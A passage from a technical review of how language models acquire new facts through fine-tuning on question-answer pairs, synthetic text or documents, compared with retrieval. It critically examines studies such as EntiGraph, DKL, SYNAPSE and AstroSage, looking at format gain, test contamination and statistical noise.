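Reasoning before answering narrows the gap. In one set of tests, switching off the components for one format lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model had to answer at once, but by 12% to 30% when it could reason first. When it reasons, the model seems to reach the fact through components that serve other formats. Researchers should therefore allow the same amount of reasoning when testing a model before and after fine-tuning, because a model that has learned to give three-word answers may lose this other way of reaching facts it still holds.

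Fine-tuning on new facts produces a similar gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught 150 invented facts to eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using ten differently worded statements of each fact. Every model learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before it could produce the answer itself. During that period, a true/false test would have shown a substantial knowledge gain, while an open question would have shown almost none. The training loss fell steadily and did not reveal the gap.

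Later training on unrelated facts widened the gap again, because the models lost the ability to state the invented facts much faster than the ability to recognise them. GPT-5.4, a large commercial model, showed the same pattern with real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score half the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

Davidson and colleagues then changed the answers to some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to check a proposed answer, they accepted the new one and often the old one too. If a later paper overturned the finding about tantalum and LLZO, a model trained on both papers in turn might state the corrected finding but still confirm the old one when asked to check it.

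So there is no single quantity of knowledge for the difference of differences to measure. The 23 points in the invented example are the gain on one kind of question. A true/false test of the same model could show a larger gain, and a multi-hop test a smaller one. A laboratory can still calculate the gain separately for each format. If chemists will ask the model open questions, the gain on reworded open questions is the relevant one.

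## Question-answer pairs compared with training on, or retrieving, the papers

Every fact in a faithful question-answer pair is already in the paper it was generated from, along with many facts that the teacher model left out. A laboratory could therefore train on the papers themselves, or put the right paper in the prompt without any training. In small fine-tuning runs by Zhao and colleagues, models learned more from pairs than from articles. In larger experiments, a mixture of pairs and running text has tended to work better than either alone. For questions about a single fact, a model usually does best with the relevant passage in its prompt.

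### Pairs before documents

*Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. A language model generated about five question-answer pairs for each article. For 256 of the films, Llama 2 trained on the article but not on its pairs, which served as the closed-book test. The model's training pairs came from 1,720 other film articles.

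Before training on the 256 articles, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 9.5% of the test questions correctly. After ten passes over the articles, it could predict almost every token in them but answered only 27.6% of the questions correctly. The original model answered 72.2% correctly when it had the relevant article in its prompt.

One reason for the gap is that many facts appear in sentences that don't name their subject. The article on *Oppenheimer* contains "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" without repeating the film's title. The sentence about the cubic form in the LLZO passage mentions neither LLZO nor tantalum. Jiang and colleagues reasoned that a model would store such facts in a more accessible way if it had first learned how people ask for them. They called this pre-instruction-tuning because training on question-answer pairs normally comes after training on the documents.

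| Order of training | Correct answers, 7B model |
|---|---|
| Test articles only | 27.6% |
| All articles, then pairs (the usual order) | 30.3% |
| All articles and pairs mixed | 39.4% |
| Pairs, then their articles, then test articles | 32.5% |
| Pairs mixed with their articles, then test articles | 45.4% |
| Pairs alone, then pairs mixed with their articles, then test articles | 48.1% |
| Pairs mixed with their articles, then pairs alone, then test articles | 44.4% |

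The fourth row is low because the model forgot the pairs while it trained on their articles. Its accuracy on those pairs fell from almost perfect to 30%. Mixing the pairs with the articles prevented this and gave 45.4%, and starting with the pairs alone raised the result to 48.1%. The last row uses the same training as the 48.1% version in a different order, so extra training on pairs can't fully explain the improvement. But with roughly 1,260 test questions, the standard error of the 2.7-point rise is about 2 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

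Another experiment gives stronger evidence that order matters. The model scored 38.2% when it saw an article's pairs three times and then the article three times, but 27.2% when the article came first. When the model instead went through the whole set three times, the scores were closer, at 45.9% with the pairs first and 43.2% with the article first, probably because from the second pass onward it had already seen every article's pairs.

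The usual order also trains the model on the same pairs, so format gain is unlikely to explain the rise from 30.3% to 45.4%. The number of passes does matter, though, since three passes over the pairs and their articles gave the 45.4% and a single pass gave only 33.3%. The usual order used one pass over the pairs because more passes generally lowered the score.

The pairs were about other films, so they improved the model's ability to learn from plain text without supplying the tested facts. A laboratory might therefore need pairs for only some of its papers. Practice on articles and pairs about subjects other than film also helped, with the model answering 36.9% of the film questions, compared with 23.6% for the usual order. Jiang and colleagues did not test the method on scientific documents.

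### Many texts about each document

A laboratory can also generate more running text about each document. In the doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) calls this synthetic continued pretraining and does it with a method named EntiGraph. A language model first lists the entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts. It then receives the document with two or three of the entities and writes a text about how they are related. A document with 30 entities has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible triples, so a single prompt can produce thousands of different texts. For the LLZO passage, one text might relate tantalum and conductivity, which the passage mentions in separate sentences.

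Yang applied EntiGraph to 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, using GPT-4 to expand their 1.3 million tokens to 455 million. Yang then trained Llama 3 8B on this text for two passes, mixing in some general text to limit forgetting. The model's accuracy on 4,609 four-option, closed-book questions rose from 39.49% to 56.22%, above GPT-4's 51.30% without the documents. The scoring discarded unreadable responses and picked at random among the readable ones, so parse failures can't explain the rise.

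Training on the original 1.3 million tokens made the model worse. Paraphrases helped, but their benefit grew slowly, and Yang stopped generating them at 38 million tokens. With EntiGraph, each doubling of the text added about the same number of points of accuracy, up to 455 million tokens.

Yang explains the shape of this curve with a simplified model of learning. A document states some relations between entities directly, and others follow from a chain of stated relations. Each generated text takes two entities and spells out the chain between them, if there is one. After *t* texts, the share of all possible relations that the model knows lies between two curves of the form

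$$p + C\,(1 - c^{\,t})$$

where *p* is the share that the document states directly, *C* is roughly the share that some chain connects, and *c* is a number slightly below 1 that differs between the two curves. The generated texts add no outside knowledge, so growth must eventually stop. A more detailed version of the model predicts fast growth at first, then the logarithmic stretch, then a plateau.

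#### The comparison with pairs

Yang also had GPT-4 convert the articles into question-answer pairs, repeating the request until it had produced 28 million tokens. Accuracy rose steeply as this data increased, and EntiGraph reached similar accuracy with more tokens. For a laboratory that already has the data and wants to spend less on training, pairs look like the better choice.

The question-answer pairs were expensive to generate, however. Each request included a whole article, around 5,000 tokens on average, but GPT-4 returned only short questions and answers. The 28 million tokens of pairs cost over $5,000 at September 2024 prices, or about $180 per million. At that rate, generating as many tokens as EntiGraph did would have cost more than $80,000. Yang reports that the EntiGraph text was much cheaper overall because each request returned more text. This cost advantage depends on how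 providers charge for input, and asking for more pairs per request would reduce it.

Yang describes the comparison with pairs as preliminary, and it does not control for format. Pairs resemble the test more closely than essays about entities do, so more of their gain may come from practice at answering questions. The thesis does address the teacher-model confound for EntiGraph. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is the same size as the student, wrote the texts instead of GPT-4, accuracy was lower at every amount of text but rose at the same rate.

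Texts about relations can also introduce errors. In a sample of 150 sentences, about half were subjective interpretations, and the source supported 94.4% of the rest. Interpretation is useful for questions about a short story, but in a text about a materials paper it could introduce a claim the experiment never tested.

### Pretraining on pairs alone

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, pretrained models from scratch only on instructions and answers. They turned about 18 million real user queries into templates with blanks, such as a request to compare two unnamed things, and matched the templates to web documents. A model with 3 billion parameters filled in the blanks and took the answer from the document, copying at least 80% of each answer's text. To copy a span, the model wrote only the first and last few words and a program inserted the rest, which made it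 practical to produce about a billion pairs.

The FineInstructions paper compared models with 1.8 billion parameters, each trained on about 300 billion tokens from the same source documents. On MixEval, a selection of questions from academic tests, the model trained on the FineInstructions data scored 33.0% and the one trained on ordinary documents scored 24.0%. A model trained on an older kind of synthetic data, in which each document comes with questions about it, scored 27.1%. Many of those questions, such as "What club does Helen like?", make no sense without the document.

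The 9-point lead over ordinary documents may include a lot of format gain, because the model trained on documents had no separate practice at answering questions. Patel and colleagues inspected the answers and found that all the models formatted them reasonably well, but unlike Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, they did not give the models equal practice before the test. Scoring by the probability of each option wouldn't settle the matter, because a model trained on FineInstructions tends to write long answers and gives short ones a low probability, so its score would understate its knowledge. The 5.9-point lead over the older synthetic data is better evidence, since both models had trained on questions.

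### Documents with few pairs

Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, relied mainly on documents. Continued pretraining tends to damage an assistant's ability to follow instructions, so they trained a LoRA on the base model from which the assistant had been made, and then added it to the assistant's weights:

$$\theta^* = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + \alpha\,\Delta\theta_{\text{documents}}$$

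Here Δθ is the change that the base model learned from the documents, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to add. Besides the documents, the training data included pairs with half as many words as the source. Bhushan and colleagues compared the result with RAFT and PA-RAG, two methods that fine-tune the assistant on pairs. These are the closed-book scores of Mistral-7B-Instruct, in percent:

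| Training | IBM technical manual | Ten QuALITY articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 17.6 |
| RAFT, pairs with twice as many words as the source | 56.9 | 11.7 |
| PA-RAG, about ten times as many words, with several answers per question | 64.2 | 10.8 |
| DKL | 73.8 | 25.8 |

A version of DKL with no pairs at all also beat both pair-based methods on the manual.

Training on question-answer pairs made the assistant worse on the QuALITY articles, which Bhushan and colleagues attribute to uneven coverage. For instance, the teacher model wrote three questions about a short-term risk of AI and only one about a long-term risk, although the source passage covered both at similar length. The fine-tuned models then tended to answer questions about long-term risks with short-term ones, even when the prompt contained the right passage. A student model trained on SciQAG's ten pairs per paper could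 develop a similar bias if most of the pairs concern one result.

The comparison puts pairs at a disadvantage, though. Bhushan and colleagues trained the pair-based models until their validation loss stopped improving, but trained DKL until its training loss levelled off. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that early stopping can select a model that has learned few new facts. The methods also differ in which model they train, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of documents.

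A smaller experiment better isolates what pairs add to training on the text. Two versions of DKL were trained on the whole manual, and one was also trained on pairs from chapters 1 to 3. The pairs raised closed-book accuracy on those chapters from 52.8% to 79.2%. On chapters 4 and 5, accuracy rose only from 66.0% to 68.6%. The reported standard errors imply a test of about 310 questions, so this smaller rise could easily be chance. Practice with the question format should have helped with all the chapters, so most of the 26-point gain probably came from repeating the content of chapters 1 to 3 in question form.

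Jiang and colleagues found a much larger benefit from pairs about other documents. Their Llama 2 model had not been instruction-tuned, whereas DKL adds what it learns to an assistant that already answers questions well. Pre-instruction-tuning may therefore help a current assistant less than it helped Llama 2.

### Text built from single facts

Uneven coverage is less of a problem if the generator starts from a list of facts. In *AFCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 312.7 million short statements from 6.7 million Wikipedia articles, using separate prompts for prose, lists, tables and numbers. For each statement they selected, a language model wrote several kinds of text, including summaries, paraphrases, continuations of a passage and question-answer pairs.

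The resulting text included 85.1% of a sample of facts from the source articles. Two methods that give the generator a passage without specifying which facts to include reached 73.0% and 77.0%. The gap was wider for articles with 100 or more facts, at 82.5% against 61.2% and 66.5%. The other two methods often left out rows of tables and reduced exact dates to years. They would probably lose similar details from a materials paper with a long table of compositions and conductivities.

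Wang and colleagues then trained OLMo 3 7B on 20 billion tokens of each kind of text. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on three tests of factual knowledge.

| Training text | SimpleQA | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.63 | 23.06 | 27.78 |
| EntiGraph, adapted | 3.91 | 23.53 | 26.56 |
| Pairs only, half the facts | 4.77 | 24.84 | 27.60 |
| Pairs only, one pair per fact | 4.90 | 25.72 | 28.22 |
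| Pairs only, several pairs per fact | 5.32 | 27.03 | 29.14 |
| All kinds of text | 5.63 | 29.80 | 29.82 |

Models learned facts from question-answer pairs, but they learned more from a mixture of formats. The difference is clearest on PopQA, where the 2.8-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance because the benchmark has over 14,000 questions. Covering all the facts once also worked slightly better than covering half of them more often. Even so, the best model answered fewer than 6% of the SimpleQA questions.

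EntiGraph's poor result and Yang's better one came from very different amounts of text per document. Yang generated about 1.7 million tokens per document, while the poor result came from 20 billion tokens spread over 6.7 million articles, or only about 3,000 each. EntiGraph's strength is that it keeps producing useful new text, which is unlikely to help much at that scale. The tests also differ. SimpleQA and PopQA test single facts, while many QuALITY questions are about how the parts of a story fit together.

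The studies agree that restating a source in varied forms works better than repeating it, and those that compared a mixture of formats or stages with a single one mostly found the mixture better. They disagree about the value of question-answer pairs partly because they measure different things. The Yang and Bhushan studies tested models on the documents used in training, the Wang study on general factual questions, and the Patel study on broad tests and the kinds of requests users make. The Bhushan study's chapter experiment comes closest to comparing taught and untaught facts. None of the four studies trained on a collection of research papers, and Wang and colleagues list scientific literature among the domains they have not tested.

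### Supplying the paper at answer time

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and adds them to the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. In Yang's experiments, retrieval raised the original Llama 3 8B from 39.49% to 60.35%. EntiGraph training without retrieval raised it to 56.22%, about 80% of the improvement from retrieval, and took about 41 hours on eight high-end GPUs. The two together reached 62.60%.

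Retrieval was unusually easy in this test because every question named the article and its author, and the search found the right article 99.63% of the time. A chemist asking about doped LLZO may not know which paper has the answer. In Bhushan and colleagues' tests, retrieval succeeded on only a little over half of the questions, judging from the published accuracies. When retrieval failed on questions about the manual, the original assistant answered 54.2% correctly and DKL 79.3%. When it succeeded, they answered 86.3% and 92.1% correctly. Training therefore helped most when retrieval failed. Even so, DKL correctly answered only 21.8% of the questions about the QuALITY articles for which retrieval failed.

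#### Multi-hop questions about science and recent events

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, reached a different ranking, with fine-tuning on questions ahead of retrieval. They used QASC, a set of science questions with eight options each, and over 10,000 questions with four options each about events in 2024, after their models' training cutoffs. These are the results for Mistral-7B, with the chemistry questions representing QASC:

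| Method | QASC, chemistry | Events of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 27.6% |
| Continued pretraining on the source text | 35.6% | 32.0% |
| Retrieval | 62.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions | 81.2% | 81.3% |

The fine-tuned model had several advantages that had little to do with knowledge. It chose its answer with an added output layer trained for this task, while the other models had to assign the highest probability to the right letter. One language model wrote the training questions about 2024 and another wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same short passages, so some training questions probably revealed test answers. The fine-tuned model may also have learned to recognise machine-written wrong options.

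The model probably did not store many of the events. The researchers applied LoRA only to parts of the attention layers, an approach that taught almost no new facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. A control model fine-tuned on questions about other events would have shown how much of the 81.3% required knowledge of 2024.

The same choice of layers may have held back continued pretraining. The reported settings also cut off training sequences at 300 tokens, although the passages were 1,000 tokens long, so the model may have missed more than half of the text. The study is therefore weak evidence about either kind of training. Its evidence for retrieval is much stronger, because retrieval more than doubled accuracy on new events without changing the model.

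#### Inserting 542 invented facts

Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, avoided the problem of prior knowledge by inventing events for the years 2030 to 2035, such as typhoons and football tournaments. They gave 542 facts about these events to three assistants with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With the facts in the prompt, the assistants answered 90.86% of the single-fact questions correctly. After fine-tuning on generated pairs, either with LoRA or by changing a single layer, they answered only 12.02% correctly across all question types.

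The 12% is far below what Kaplan and colleagues achieved with fine-tuning, although they tested the facts in the same wording used in training. The low score is therefore probably due more to this training set-up than to a general limit of fine-tuning.

Zheng and colleagues' own training method, SYNAPSE, did much better. The model trains first on generated news articles about the events, then on pairs of responses, learning to prefer a correct answer with its reasoning to an outdated answer, an invented one or an unnecessary refusal. Llama 3.1 8B reached 73.67% overall with SYNAPSE, compared with an average of 63.32% for the methods that put facts in the prompt.

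SYNAPSE's advantage was largest on questions about the consequences of an event, such as its effect on the economy. The in-prompt methods averaged 32.65% on these questions and declined to answer 44.13% of them. An answer counted as correct if it named one relevant effect and the right trend, so a model could earn many points by giving plausible answers instead of declining. Some of SYNAPSE's lead may therefore come from giving the kind of answer that scores well on this test.

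On single-fact questions, putting the facts in the prompt still worked better than SYNAPSE. In 64% of the cases where the best in-prompt method was right and SYNAPSE was wrong, the answer involved a number, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Adding ten retrieved facts to SYNAPSE's prompt removed this weakness. Zhao and colleagues also found numbers hard to teach by fine-tuning. A chemist asking about the sixtyfold rise in LLZO's conductivity would be better served by a model that can look up the paper.

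### Training with documents in the prompt

A laboratory that plans to use retrieval might also put the source passages in the prompt during training. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, found that this has a drawback. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each training prompt contained eight documents, and only their relevance varied, with none, four or all eight coming from the question's own field.

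They then tested the models on new questions from the same fields. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test prompt contained documents supporting the right answer, but did worse with no documents and were more easily misled by documents supporting a wrong answer. The drop without supporting documents remained when irrelevant documents were included to match the training format, so the unfamiliar layout of a prompt without documents was not the only cause.

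Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that a model has less need to store information in its weights if the prompt supplies it. They define *I*ₖ(ρ) as the smallest amount of information about a task that the weights must hold to keep the error at or below ρ when the prompt has length *k*. For any longer prompt length *m*,

$$I_m(\rho) \le I_k(\rho)$$

The proof is that a model with a longer prompt can always ignore the extra text, so it never needs to store more than a model with a shorter one. This shows that a model can manage while storing less, but not that training will make it do so. The researchers also measured where training changed the network, and found that with informative documents in the prompt, the pressure to change shifted from the feed-forward parts, which are better at learning new facts, to the attention parts.

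The test questions did not appear in the training data, so the lower scores without documents mainly reflect the models losing access to knowledge they already had. The scores don't directly measure how well the models stored new facts. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* measured this directly and found a similar decline.

The choice of training method therefore depends on how people will use the model. If chemists will ask it questions without a search system, the training prompts should not include the papers. If it will always receive retrieved passages, training with them should help, but the laboratory also needs to test it with irrelevant and misleading passages, because a search for tantalum-doped LLZO can easily return a paper about a different dopant.

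## What models trained on scientific literature show

Researchers have trained language models for astronomy, materials science, bioinformatics and medicine on scientific papers or on question-answer pairs written from them. Most report higher scores than the original models. They rarely compare scores on taught and untaught facts or train a control model, so each study can rule out only some possible sources of its gain. The astronomy models are the most informative because their developers scored some training stages separately and ran a control for answer format.

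### Astronomy conversations that lowered scores

In *AstroLLaMA-Chat*, Perkowski, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe an early astronomy assistant based on Llama 2 7B. They first trained it on the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of about 300,000 papers, then fine-tuned it on some 31,000 conversations. Of these, 10,356 were question-answer pairs that GPT-4 wrote from abstracts, and the rest came from general datasets.

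Perkowski and colleagues published sample answers but no test scores. They judged the model better than GPT-4 on some highly specialised topics, though more prone to hallucination. One sample answer suggests that the model had learned from its training text to write as if the reader had just seen an abstract. Asked about the evidence for cosmological parity violation, the model begins "The study provides indirect evidence", although the question mentions no study.

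In *AstroMLab 2*, Pan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this model and trained larger ones on the same conversations. Their test used 4,425 four-option questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from 885 articles in a leading review journal. They scored the models both by the probability of each answer letter and by written answers in which the model had to explain its reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after fine-tuning. For the original Llama models, the fine-tuning was Meta's own assistant training.

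| Model | Before, by letter | After, by letter | After, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.3 | 62.6 | 50.3 |
| AstroLLaMA 7B | 44.3 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.0 | 73.6 | 72.9 |
| AstroLLaMA 8B | 71.9 | 68.4 | 61.8 |
| AstroLLaMA 8B, trained on paper summaries | 72.3 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 73.9 | 71.4 | 70.7 |
| AstroLLaMA 70B | 76.0 | 75.4 | 64.7 |

Training on the conversations lowered the letter score of all the new AstroLLaMA models. The first 8-billion-parameter model dropped 3.5 points, which is unlikely to be chance because the standard error of a difference between two scores is about 1 point. The largest model's letter score hardly changed, but its written answers scored 10.7 points lower than its letters. Missing knowledge can't explain this gap, because both scores came from the same weights. Parse failures can't explain it either, because GPT-4o interpreted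 any answer the scoring program could not read. The model probably reasoned poorly when it had to write out its reasoning.

Meta's general assistant training raised Llama 2 7B's letter score by 11.3 points, but the assistant's written answers scored no better than the original model's letters. A laboratory that compared an astronomy assistant with the original Llama 2 7B by letter score alone could therefore have reported a large gain that had nothing to do with astronomy.

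Pan and colleagues didn't train a version on the general conversations alone, so they couldn't separate the effect of the 10,356 pairs from that of the conversations. The new models also had little opportunity to learn facts from the pairs, because training covered each pair only once, at a learning rate about one sixty-seventh of the rate in continued pretraining.

The continued pretraining raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score 2.1 points above Llama 2 70B's, left the 8-billion-parameter models level with Llama 3 8B, and made the smallest model 7 points worse.

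### AstroSage

de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving GPT-4o Level Performance in Astronomy*, attributed the poor results partly to inadequate fine-tuning data, so they generated far more. A language model wrote over 11 million pairs from about 250,000 preprints. Another prompt had a language model rate each pair for correctness, relevance to astronomers, overall quality and whether it made sense on its own. De Haan and colleagues kept the 8.8 million pairs with perfect ratings. That is about 35 per paper, compared with roughly eight in SciQAG.

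De Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025) later applied a similar method to a larger model in *AstroMLab 4*. The table compares the two models.

| | AstroSage 8B | AstroSage 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Continued pretraining | Preprints, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and about 800 textbooks, two passes | A cleaned version of the same texts, with general web text, two and a half passes |
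| Fine-tuning | Generated pairs, paper summaries and general instructions, six passes | Astronomy pairs, general instructions and worked reasoning, two passes |
| Merging with Meta's assistant | 75% AstroSage, 25% Meta | 85% AstroSage, 15% Meta |
| Score of the original model | 75.7% | 82.5% |
| Score of AstroSage | 81.9% | 89.0% |

The scores come from a revised version of the astronomy test with 3,846 questions. On the earlier version, which had 4,425, the smaller AstroSage scored 80.9% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9%. All these gains are far too large to be due to chance.

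#### What each stage contributed

The best evidence concerns merging, which combines the weights of two models. Merging raised the smaller AstroSage's astronomy score, and de Haan and colleagues tested whether the merged model recalled more astronomy or only followed instructions better. They fine-tuned the unmerged AstroSage on unrelated multiple-choice questions with the same output format as the test. It scored almost the same as the merged model, so the gain from merging came mainly from following the format better.

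This control doesn't show how much of the full 8-point gain came from learning the test format, because the original Llama did not get the same practice. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that such practice would not have helped it much. Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, scored between 72.0% and 73.6% with every method, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't seem to have lowered its score much.

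The effects of continued pretraining and of the pairs are harder to separate, because the published astronomy scores are for the finished model. In preliminary experiments, Pan and colleagues found that continued pretraining on the full text of astronomy papers did not improve an 8-billion-parameter model, but that adding other, more carefully chosen astronomy texts did. AstroSage's gain may therefore come from the textbooks and Wikipedia articles, from the millions of pairs, or from both. AstroSage's continued pretraining also used a learning rate 7.5 times as high, which may have helped the model learn more from the papers.

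The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had already fine-tuned the same Llama model on much the same general instructions but without the astronomy data, which makes its model a suitable control for AstroSage. De Haan and colleagues compared the two on general tests. The control's score on the astronomy test would show how much of AstroSage's gain comes from the general instructions.

The fine-tuning data also included questions about the training papers' titles, dates, preprint numbers and first authors. These questions were the study's most direct attempt to teach isolated facts, but after six passes over the data, the model could not reliably name a paper's first author from its preprint number. De Haan and colleagues suggest a higher learning rate or more passes. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, a model learned most of 800 equally arbitrary codes, but only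 after 20 passes. AstroSage may have learned astronomical findings more easily than authors' names because findings have more connections to what Llama had already learned.

#### Leaving out the review articles

De Haan and colleagues excluded the review articles on which the test questions were based from AstroSage's training data, so the model could not learn the answers directly from those articles during that training. But review articles summarise other papers, and AstroSage was trained on many of those papers and on question-answer pairs generated from them.

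One test question asks for the initial masses of the stars that become planetary nebulae. The answer, 1.0 to 1.5 solar masses, comes from a review published in 1971, but the same fact could easily appear in a textbook, a Wikipedia article or the introduction of a later paper. Llama might also have learned it in its original pretraining but been unable to recall it until the astronomy training made it easier to retrieve. A correct answer from AstroSage is therefore not enough to determine where the model learned the fact, or whether a generated pair contributed.

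Researchers could isolate the effect of the question-answer pairs by training a model on the text of every paper but on the pairs from only a random half, then asking it about findings from both halves.

The revision of the test gives an indirect hint that AstroSage learned details from individual papers. Before testing the larger model, de Haan and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to delete 579 questions that depended on the content of a particular article and to reword others. On the remaining questions, the smaller AstroSage's lead over Llama shrank from 8.0 to 6.2 points. If the scores on the two versions are comparable, AstroSage answered about 74% of the deleted questions correctly and Llama about 54%, a lead of 20 points. They may not be comparable, because the new wording and new prompts in the revised test may also have changed the scores.

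The larger AstroSage matched GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, general models from late 2025 that have since been superseded. Its 6.5-point gain is close to the smaller model's 6.2 points, even though the two had different amounts of fine-tuning. Better general fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which differs from Llama 3.1 70B mainly in its later training, scored only 82.6%. De Haan and colleagues don't give separate scores for the larger model's training stages, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the question-answer pairs.

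Neither model is likely to have a substantial format gain over Llama, though the experiments don't rule one out. The experiments also don't separate knowledge gain from access gain, or the effect of the question-answer pairs from the effect of the running text.

### One invented paper and 65,000 real ones

In *Teaching Specific Scientific Knowledge into Large Language Models through Additional Training*, Hatakeyama-Sato, Igarashi and colleagues (2023) began by writing a fictional 160-word text about an artificial intelligence system that invents a polymer called PolyAI in 2033. They trained Llama 2 assistants on this text, which could not have been in the models' earlier training data. They then asked the models five questions about it and scored the answers from 0, for none of the expected keywords, to 1, for all of them.

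After training on the original text alone, the 7-billion-parameter model scored only 0.1 to 0.3, although it had memorised the text. Even these scores overstate what it had learned, because some of the keywords it was scored on, such as the researcher's name, are already in the questions. If every keyword within a question counts equally, a model that repeated the questions would score 0.14.

GPT-4 then rewrote the text as questions and answers, an article, an interview and a textbook passage. With at least three versions and five passes over them, the score rose above 0.7. Access gain can't explain this because the facts were invented, and a large format gain is unlikely because the models were already assistants. Some of the improvement may come from memorised wording, because the question-and-answer version contains close variants of the test questions. For example, one training question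 is about how the AI addressed the synthesis problem, and a test question is about how it overcame the limitation of the synthesis reaction.

The researchers also tried to teach the invented facts alongside unrelated scientific texts. When they trained all the weights, the model still scored above 0.9 with about 100 unrelated texts, but 0.4 to 0.7 with more than 500. With LoRA, they found settings that kept the score above 0.9 with about 1,000 unrelated texts.

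These settings were the best of roughly 4,500 trials. They used added matrices of width 100, which is larger than usual, including some in the feed-forward parts of the network. Translations into Spanish, German, Italian, Chinese and Korean helped, but the textbook version and a Japanese translation did not. The search used the same five questions to choose the settings and measure the result, so the best settings may be partly tuned to those questions.

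#### The real papers

For the second part of the study, Hatakeyama-Sato and colleagues collected about 65,000 open-access papers on subjects such as chemistry and materials. Claude v1, an early model from Anthropic, wrote about 48,000 question-answer pairs from the papers' introductions. About two thirds of the pairs included the relevant passage in the prompt, so a model could answer without memorizing the fact.

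The test had 250 questions about a set of target papers, roughly half open-ended and half multiple choice, plus 50 MMLU questions on college chemistry and physics. The researchers kept the 250 questions out of the training data but allowed the target papers in it. They ran more than 1,700 trials with different settings and mixtures of text.

For open answers, the introductions of the target papers and their machine translations were the most useful training text. Adding the abstracts and conclusions of the same papers did not clearly help and sometimes lowered the score. The questions came from the introductions, and the other sections often don't contain the same facts. Text from unrelated papers also generally lowered the score. This pattern is some evidence that the models learned facts from the text, since the benefit of practice with scientific language would not depend so much on whether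 the text contained the answers.

But the gain was small. One of the best models scored about 0.15 for overlap with the reference answers, up from 0.12, and 0.58, up from 0.55, when GPT-4 graded how much of the required information its answers contained. With about 130 open questions, gains this small could easily be due to chance, especially because the researchers selected the model from many trials on the same questions.

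Multiple-choice scores, by contrast, rose with the number of question-answer examples in the training data and approached 100% once there were more than about 1,000. Hatakeyama-Sato and colleagues suspect that the models had mainly adapted to the question format.

Each multiple-choice question recombined questions and answers about the same passage, so the wrong options were answers to other questions. A model can often eliminate such options without knowing the paper. Nearly perfect multiple-choice scores alongside almost unchanged open answers are therefore a sign that the models learned the question format and adapted to the test. Scores on the MMLU questions rose in some trials and fell in others, so the training had no consistent benefit for general science.

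### PRSGPT and BioStarsGPT

Muneeb and Ascher (2026) trained two kinds of specialised assistant for *An Empirical Analysis of Fine-Tuning Large Language Models on Bioinformatics Literature*. PRSGPT answers questions about 32 software tools for calculating polygenic risk scores, which estimate a person's genetic risk of a disease from many genetic variants. BioStarsGPT answers questions like those on BioStars, an online forum for bioinformatics.

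Gemini 2.5 wrote more than 28,000 question-answer pairs for PRSGPT and 154,282 for BioStarsGPT. Few of them came from research papers, despite the study's title. Articles supplied 7.6% of the PRSGPT pairs, while project websites and Python code supplied about 70%. The BioStarsGPT pairs came from forum posts.

Muneeb and Ascher fine-tuned several models with LoRA, and Qwen2.5-7B did best on both sets. They tested it on 100 withheld pairs from each set and measured how closely its answers matched Gemini's. In the table, ROUGE-1 measures overlap in single words, and BLEU-4 measures overlap in sequences of up to four words. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

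| Test and measure | Gemini 2.5 | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRSGPT, identical answers | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| PRSGPT, ROUGE-1 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| PRSGPT, BLEU-4 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| BioStarsGPT, identical answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BioStarsGPT, ROUGE-1 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| BioStarsGPT, BLEU-4 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Gemini 2.5 generated the reference answers, but when it answered without the source, it scored lower than the much smaller Qwen model. Muneeb and Ascher attribute this to its long, detailed replies. These measures therefore depend heavily on the form of an answer, and a model can gain many points by learning to match the length of the reference answers without learning any facts.

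A more serious problem with the PRSGPT scores is that the training data very likely contained some of the test answers or close copies of them. The model reproduced 41 of 100 written answers word for word, which would be very unlikely otherwise. The study also gives conflicting descriptions of how the question-answer pairs were split. One keeps each group of similar questions in a single set, while the other spreads each group across the training and test sets.

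If the second description is correct, the model probably trained on near-copies of the test questions. Manuals, websites and code for the same tool often repeat the same text, and Gemini wrote questions about each source separately. Muneeb and Ascher removed duplicates only if they were more than 95% similar. The PRSGPT scores are therefore weak evidence that the model did more than memorise wording, although memorising an answer about a tool does mean storing the fact.

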